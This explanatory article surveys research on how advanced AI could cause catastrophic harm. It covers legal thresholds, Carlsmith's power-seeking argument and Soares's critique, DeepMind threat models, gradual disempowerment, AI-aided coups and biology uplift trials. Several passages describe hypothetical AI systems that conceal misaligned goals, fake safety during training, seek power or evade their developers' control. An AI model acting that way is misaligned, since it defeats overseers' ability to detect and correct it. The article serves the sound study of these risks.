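# Research on How Advanced AI Could Cause Catastrophic Harm, and What Priority It Gets

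## What counts as a pathway to catastrophe

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as mass death, economic ruin or a lasting loss of human control over society. Computer scientists do much of the work, alongside biologists, security specialists, forecasters and lawyers. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, so researchers rely on indirect evidence from written scenarios, trials with volunteers, tests of AI models, smaller incidents, expert estimates and numerical models of risk.

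Most of this research concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, unlike older systems that did one job, such as reading number plates. Developers increasingly run frontier models as agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Given a goal, an agent may search the web, write and run code, send messages and check its own results over many steps, with little supervision. An agent may therefore carry out a bad plan itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

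A pathway is a chain of steps from a property of an AI system to a concrete harm. A threat model is a fuller account that covers who or what causes the harm, by which pathway, and under what conditions. "AI could cause a pandemic" is neither, because it leaves out the steps and conditions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say a threat model for deliberate abuse should cover the system's capabilities, the kind of person using it, what that person does with it, and the damage to expect. Spelling this out shows what to test. If one step needs a particular skill and a model lacks it, that pathway is closed for now. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, describes how a developer in 2023 set up an agent called ChaosGPT with the aim of destroying humanity. The agent gathered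 material on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but nearly all the steps from its goal to the harm were missing.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have, such as search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to what would exist without it. The same uplift can add very different amounts of risk, depending on how much harm a success would do. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. If AI help raises the chance to one in 10,000, the uplift is tenfold, but the expected number of successes rises only from 0.01 to 0.1. That increase adds about one expected death if a success kills ten people, and 90,000 if it kills a million.

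### Where the line for catastrophe lies

Definitions of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. One at the high end comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. The top rating meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten kinds of harm the experts had to consider, from physical injury to loss of privacy.

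California put its line far lower when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the text of the law, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft had 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

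- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures. One difference, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that evading control counts in New York only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This makes the definition of catastrophic risk a little circular.

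Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its first set of safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

| Source | People | Money | Other harm | Condition on the cause |
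|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm | Any route, within five years |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | None | One incident, with one of three kinds of conduct by a frontier model |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None given | The model directly causes it, and it would not have happened otherwise |

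An incident that kills 60 people exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53, but the scale that Saeri and colleagues used rates it as "substantial", the level for 1 to 99 casualties. An incident that kills 5,000 exceeds both California's and Anthropic's thresholds, but the experts' threshold is 200 times higher. For slow harms, the experts' scale is more inclusive than SB 53. If a country slid into authoritarian rule over several years with the help of AI surveillance, the harm could reach the top of the experts' scale, but it could not meet SB 53's definition because there would be no single incident.

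These choices affect what gets researched. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planning stage, where an organisation sets its scope and criteria, determines which impacts get emphasis, which tools people use and how much risk they accept. A company that works from SB 53's definition has a legal reason to study weapons, autonomous crime and escape from control, but hardly any legal reason to study unemployment. On the experts' scale, unemployment easily counts as catastrophic, because the $100 billion threshold is roughly the damage from one very bad hurricane. Such a low threshold is also a weakness. Saeri and colleagues concede that their markers may not be equivalent (authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million) and that experts may have pictured different pathways to the same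 threshold. A probability of "catastrophe" on this scale therefore combines outcomes that few people would consider similarly severe.

SB 53 also contains something close to a test of marginal risk. It excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. The comparison is therefore with sources such as libraries and search engines, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

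The law's definition of a frontier model now leaves out some highly capable models. Both states use training compute as a proxy for capability, with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is well above it, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ in figures Our World in Data published in December 2026. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own disclosure, that most Claude models released in 2026 are below it, including some that set performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on updating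 the definition, with the first due by 1 January 2027. For research, it is safer to use the looser definition, which is based on capability.

### Four sources of harm

Shah and colleagues sort harms by asking who, if anyone, means ill, because the answer decides which defences can work. They separate four areas.

**Misuse** occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. Defences against misuse are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from such people by limiting access, monitoring use and securing the model against theft.

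In **misalignment**, the AI system is itself the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" is used very broadly, and covers biases that work like instincts and harm that the system doesn't try to hide. The defences are better training and, if that fails, treating the system like an untrusted employee.

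**Mistakes** have no adversary at all. The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead there.

**Structural risks** are risks of harm that many people, organisations or AI systems cause together, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not prevent. One example in *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the paper, is the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions.

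The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues say. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it off the company's computers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

The paper covers only half of the risk categories it lays out. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI error. CAIS divides the risks differently, into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and gives accidents much more weight. It cites Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk, and argues that AI lacks both the thorough understanding and the strict standards of nuclear engineering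 or rocketry. Part of this dispute is about how much harm counts as severe. Shah and colleagues admit that severe harm from mistakes looks rare partly because severe harm "is a very high bar". There is less reason to leave accidents out if the threshold is 50 casualties.

### One blackout, followed from hazard to harm

The DeepMind paper illustrates mistakes with an AI agent that runs a power grid. The example can be taken further by separating, as safety engineers do, the hazard (a condition that could lead to harm), the event (the moment something goes wrong) and the harm itself. Here the hazard is an agent that controls the flow of power but lacks the information that one transmission line needs maintenance. The event is the agent overloading the line and burning it out. This causes a power cut, and whether people die depends on the weather, the hospitals' generators and how long repairs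 take.

Safeguards are possible between each of these stages. A separate program could check the agent's commands and block any that exceed a line's limit. A spare line could carry the load. The operator could have tested the agent on a small district first, or kept it off the grid altogether. All of these safeguards would have to fail or be absent for a catastrophe to occur, so a frightening first step alone is weak evidence of a pathway to catastrophe.

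The same power line could burn out for any of the four reasons. A saboteur could direct the agent to overload it, which is misuse. In a case of misalignment, the agent could knowingly overload it against its developer's intent, perhaps because its training rewarded it for meeting demand regardless of the risk. The agent could also overload the line unknowingly because it lacks the maintenance record. Or every power company in the region could have cut its human staff to match its rivals' prices, leaving nobody able to step in, and no single firm could have prevented that by keeping its own staff.

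If an AI agent mistakenly caused 300 deaths and $5 billion in damage, Saeri and colleagues would classify the harm as "severe", one step below catastrophic. Both figures exceed SB 53's thresholds, but on a plain reading the law's definition would not cover the mistake, because the agent built no weapon, did nothing resembling murder or theft, and did not evade anyone's control. The law would count the same deaths if the agent had evaded its operator's control to cause them.

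### Safety research and capability research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research, which includes the study of pathways, aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which is a poor guide to its effect. For example, Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their four main remedies for AI mistakes, since an AI agent managing a power grid burns out fewer power lines if it understands maintenance schedules.

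Safety work can also add to the danger. CAIS warns that it may advance general capabilities, and that researchers who train a harmful model to study it may create a new hazard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its users want will also help users who want to cause serious harm. Some companies also present gains in capability as progress on safety, which CAIS calls "safetywashing".

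The unclear boundary between capabilities and safety work becomes a practical problem when someone wants to limit only capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that a law or voluntary pledge could use to cap the computing power companies spend on capabilities. Companies should not be able to evade the cap by relabelling their projects, and reasonable experts had to be able to agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, they note, but it would leave no room under the cap for safety work. They settle for a narrower definition that errs towards counting work as capabilities work, and they acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact measure. Any figure for the share of effort that goes to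 safety is therefore inexact too.

### From research problems to legal duties

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early landmark by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned a loose set of worries into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The paper dealt with accidents, not deliberate misuse, and used the term "accidents" broadly enough to cover much of what Shah and colleagues later called misalignment.

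By 2022, enough people had described routes to catastrophe that others began to review them. In *Clarifying AI X-Risk* (2022), researchers at DeepMind compared existing threat models and sorted them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 2023 CAIS overview widened the subject to include terrorism, arms races and careless organisations.

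Formal requirements and reports on catastrophic risk appeared in 2025 and 2026. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a risk report, a developer's own published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, examines the part of that report about AI systems that speed up AI research, with answers from the company to more than two dozen questions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls for avoiding recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces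 their successors, unless humans oversee it. SB 53 does not mention recursive self-improvement in its three kinds of conduct.

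## Scenarios and step-by-step arguments

With no AI catastrophe to examine, researchers started by describing how one could happen. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides these threat models into two parts. The development model explains how people build a very powerful AI system, and the risk model explains how that system causes a catastrophe. Both parts have to describe the same system. If the first describes engineers training a text predictor and the second describes a scheming AI seizing the power grid, the author has left out the step that most needs explaining, which is how the text predictor became a schemer. Shah thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either part.

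An author writing about the future can either assess whether certain developments are plausible or assume them and ask what would follow. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, draws this distinction in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) and takes the second approach. The paper assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue limitless goals by extreme means. Its conclusions apply only to futures that meet these assumptions.

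The scenarios are also not forecasts. Bales compares developing them to NASA's planning for space missions, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against, without having to show that any will happen. Bales therefore sets aside good outcomes, such as AI helping the defenders of computer networks more than the attackers. This is a sensible way to look for dangers but a poor basis for estimating their probability, because it leaves out much of what would lower the estimate.

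### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He started from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. For example, a system built to earn money for a company earns nothing once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it power as a goal.

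The argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He asks whether, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

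| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
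| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so he can multiply them to get about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051). On these figures, a trillion-dollar failure is two and a half times as likely as the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

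The two lowest figures affect the result most. For premise 3, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. A system might hide its faults by pretending to be safe, but he considered this "a fairly specific behavior" that developers would watch for. For premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the disempowerment of everyone. A failure on that scale would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. But he also saw how correction could fail. Progress might be too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, careful companies might lose business to careless ones, and a misaligned system might behave well for years after release, until openly seeking power was worth the risk of detection.

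He described the 5% as "highly-unstable". His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can produce an increase of that size. For example, raising both of the 40% figures to 60% brings the product to 11.6%.

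### Whether long arguments push the estimate down

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought that even 10% would be much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects to the method as well as the numbers. He argues that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so with *n* steps their answer ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

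The problem arises because steps often share a cause. Suppose six steps each have a 50% chance when taken alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6%. If they all depend on one unknown, such as whether governments are competent, they are true or false together and the chance is 50%. Multiplication then works only if the forecaster raises every probability after the first to 100%, and people rarely adjust that far. Soares cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who made this mistake when estimating Donald Trump's chances of winning a presidential nomination, which Trump later won.

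Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many independent parts. For example, it is no fallacy to assign a tiny probability to someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He argued that any common cause should be made a separate premise, but he saw no strong link between how hard it is to make AI systems safe, how soon they arrive and how well society responds. He did concede one correlation, that a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be closer to full disempowerment than his 40% estimate implied.

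Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result, but this is weak evidence against the objection because he had tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six-premise version multiply to 69%, so he too got a lower answer from the longer version.

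Still, the length of the chain explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Replacing only the first figure in Carlsmith's short version, for whether the technology arrives in time, with Soares's raises the result from 4.6% to 6%. Replacing the other two figures instead raises it to 59%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people would recover from a failure.

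Soares thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so a useful warning may never come. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He argues that COVID-19 cost about $10 trillion and governments still did not ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he can imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters.

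### What one group of researchers agreed on

Researchers can agree on the most likely route to catastrophe even when they disagree widely about its odds. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, by DeepMind's safety team, distinguishes two technical causes. In specification gaming, the feedback during training rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, a model trained to win human approval may learn to play down its mistakes. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, a game-playing agent that always found the prize at the right-hand end of a level might keep running right after someone moves the prize.

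Five of the threat models the team reviewed, including Carlsmith's, combined both causes and ended with a misaligned system seeking power. The team found no model in which goal misgeneralisation led to catastrophe through interactions among many systems, and said it had not analysed such interactions much.

It then asked its own members how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. They shared the assumption that advanced AI would come from scaling up deep learning and then training on human feedback, with few further breakthroughs needed. In their risk model, this training produces a system that compares plans by their outcomes and chooses the one that scores best on a measure nobody intended. The system conceals this, and the people in charge do not understand the early warnings. Researchers also struggle to read its reasoning from its internal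 workings.

The question is conditional on the catastrophe happening, so the agreement is not evidence of how likely it is. Members still disagreed about how hard the problem is to solve. In a later note under the post, one contributor still endorsed the model but was unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for the concealment step.

The companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each scenario. According to the post, Carlsmith's premises make disagreements easy to locate, but he lacks a development model, so it is hard to derive research questions from his argument. A scenario by Ajeya Cotra has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cotra follows one hypothetical model, "Alex", which learns during training that appearing safe earns the best scores, and seizes power once human control weakens. The scenario depends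 on three stated assumptions: companies race ahead, training on human feedback works well enough to produce very capable systems, and developers take only the most obvious precautions. Critics can reject the scenario by showing that one of these assumptions is false, and developers can make the third one false by taking further precautions.

### Six risks along seven dimensions

All of these scenarios concern misaligned systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers a broader set of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. It describes each risk along seven dimensions, and the table gives the entries for two very different risks.

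| Dimension | Question | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Who acts, humans or AI? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
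| Linearity | Is there a direct chain, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | First-order | First-order |

The purpose is to match defences to types of risk. Checks on customers' identities, for instance, can help against intentional harm but do little about unintended harm. Some entries are doubtful. It is hard to see why harm from a biological weapon counts as internalised, when most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in the attack. For gradual loss of control, the body of the paper gives both competency and order as "variable", but the summary table differs. Chin accepts that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

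For each risk, Chin also traces a pathway from hazard to event to consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Businesses adopt it widely because it is useful, and people lose their jobs to it. Without wages, they can no longer afford what they need to live, and they lose their autonomy. There is little to block at the start because nearly everyone wants capable AI, so most of the protection has to come later, from managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people have an income.

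Chin compares this pathway to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values in less than half an hour. The sudden crash followed a years-long move to automated trading. The comparison fits the speed of the final collapse better than the rest of the pathway, since prices recovered the same day and nobody lost their autonomy.

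Chin had to borrow a fictional story for sudden loss of control. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence and do not spell out the physical steps.

### Routes that need no sudden takeover

**Gradual disempowerment.** Chin's economic pathway comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its own civilisation without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without them. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need citizens who earn enough to tax, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey.

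AI could remove this second source of influence. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true today of governments with large oil revenues. This loss of influence doesn't require misaligned AI in the usual sense, because each system may do exactly what its owner asks. It could happen even if Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 were both false.

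The argument depends most on the assumption that AI will replace people at nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. If people remain essential to some large part of the economy, they keep their bargaining power, and those who see AI as a normal technology expect something like this. The argument also assumes that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but have plenty of political influence, but their states still depend on other people's labour.

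One objection is that people would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. If the state shares out the profits from AI, for example, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Jedlička (2026) develops the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the scenario contains feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so its society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past resistance to technology suggests that there would be opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters fought for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss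 of power less likely.

The original paper's best reply is that police and intelligence services equipped with AI could predict unrest and shut it down. This is plausible late in the process but much less so at the beginning. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because the studios still needed them. It is less clear that people would use such leverage in time. In the milder form of the scenario, they keep getting richer while their share of economic power shrinks, so there may be no obvious moment to revolt. The precedents are not very encouraging either. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

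**Accumulative risk.** The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a scenario in which harm builds up slowly and ends in collapse. In Jedlička's summary, many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic systems until they can no longer withstand a shock, and a chain of crises then makes society collapse permanently. Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

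The crucial assumption is that damage builds up faster than society repairs it. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and the society collapses if that falls to 40. If harms remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 2, the society collapses after 15 years, but if repairs restore 6, it never does. Bales, whose threat model is closely related, adds that several harms at once do much more damage than the same harms would separately. For example, disinformation that destroys trust in health authorities is far worse during an epidemic.

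Jedlička's objection about missing resistance applies with more force here, because this scenario depends on repair failing. One reply is that Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to investigate. Jedlička's own argument suggests a better one. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off conflict before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Public resistance could therefore slow the accumulation of harm or add a new shock, so taking it into account makes the future harder to predict but not clearly safer.

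**Coups aided by AI.** Tom Davidson and colleagues wrote a 2025 report on the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power. Carlsmith's estimate does not cover this, because he left out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. Kulveit and colleagues describe the basic mechanism in their discussion of security forces. A government cannot mistreat its soldiers and police too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and whoever commanded them would need far fewer people willing to obey.

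The Chilean coup of 1973, which Chin describes as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, matches this route more closely. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but popular support did not save his government once the armed forces turned against it. A future plotter with automated forces might not need the thousands of participants that the generals did.

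The scenario depends most on the assumption that AI forces would reliably obey a small group and that nobody else would have forces able to stop them. Better control over AI systems makes the first part more likely, as with other kinds of misuse. The strongest objection is that states can keep humans in charge of weapons and divide command among several institutions. *Threat Model Literature Review* raises a similar point against a different scenario, asking why countries would not require human military decision-makers. One reply draws on Kulveit and colleagues' account of rivalry between states, in which a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that does not. That pressure gives countries a reason to automate weapons, but not to give one person sole command of them. Much therefore depends on how command over such systems is arranged, which governments can still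 decide.

### From a plausible story to a probability

Scenarios are most useful as lists of things to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims and considers the evidence for some of them. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Researchers can test for that today, but not for the disempowerment of humanity.

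A positive result would not show that the later steps would follow, as with the overloaded power line. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover, and say each needs its own argument. Extinction needs the most explaining, because people live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might survive even an unprecedented disaster. The paper gives no probability for any of its pathways.

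Even if new evidence made premise 1 certain, so that APS systems were definitely possible and affordable by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because it would still depend on five other judgements about incentives, engineering and human responses. He also doubted his argument more generally because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI, and he expected this to bias his judgement in ways he could not fully correct. Researchers who build numerical risk models try to replace such judgements with measurements where they can, but they cannot get those measurements from a scenario alone.

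## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Researchers can directly measure uplift, one part of a pathway to catastrophic harm, by giving some people an AI model, leaving others with their usual tools, and comparing how well the two groups do. Most public trials relevant to catastrophic risk concern biology, where a model might make up for a person's lack of training, or persuasion, a proposed route to mass manipulation.

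### How an uplift trial works

In a well-designed trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI. If volunteers chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose the AI, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift. Random assignment spreads motivation, talent and experience across both groups.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safe task that needs similar skills. The evidence is indirect because a person who succeeds at the safe task has only some of what a real attack would require.

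Researchers also register their main outcome in advance. If AI has no effect and a team checks 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that could choose its main outcome after seeing the results might choose a false alarm.

A trial also needs enough people to have adequate statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Suppose AI doubles the success rate on a hard task from 10% to 20%. With 20 people in each group, researchers should expect two successes without AI and four with it, but luck alone often produces a gap of two. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the doubling only about 11% of the time. With 200 people in each group, that rises to about 85%. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak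 evidence that AI doesn't help.

### From written plans to a real laboratory

The early biology studies involved no laboratory work. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI published studies in 2023 and 2024 in which people looked up information or wrote plans with and without a chatbot. Neither organisation found a statistically significant gain from the models of the time. Anthropic later ran small trials and found notable gains in planning, which contributed to its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. But a good written plan may still fail if the person carrying it out has never worked in a laboratory.

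*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

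The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
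|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, estimated from a model of all the data | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The second and third rows come from an analysis that the team added afterwards. It pools all five tasks, which makes better use of the data but depends more on the team's modelling choices. All three intervals include 1, the value that would mean no effect.

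No single task showed a significant difference in the full group either, although success rates were higher with AI in four of the five. The clearest difference was in one core task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The ratio is 1.25, with an interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.60 when calculated from the counts by a standard method. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also completed it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and a larger share of the AI group reached every stage but one. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going, even though few finished.

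Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became somewhat less confident in the models, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What the null result implies for newer models

The main result is imprecise even for mid-2025 models. Its interval runs from a success rate about three-quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is evidence against very large uplift from those models, such as a tenfold increase in novices' success, but it cannot rule out a doubling.

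Newer models could well help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a project by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked at a part of one core task that requires a correct choice but no manual skill. Hong's team had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the task, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

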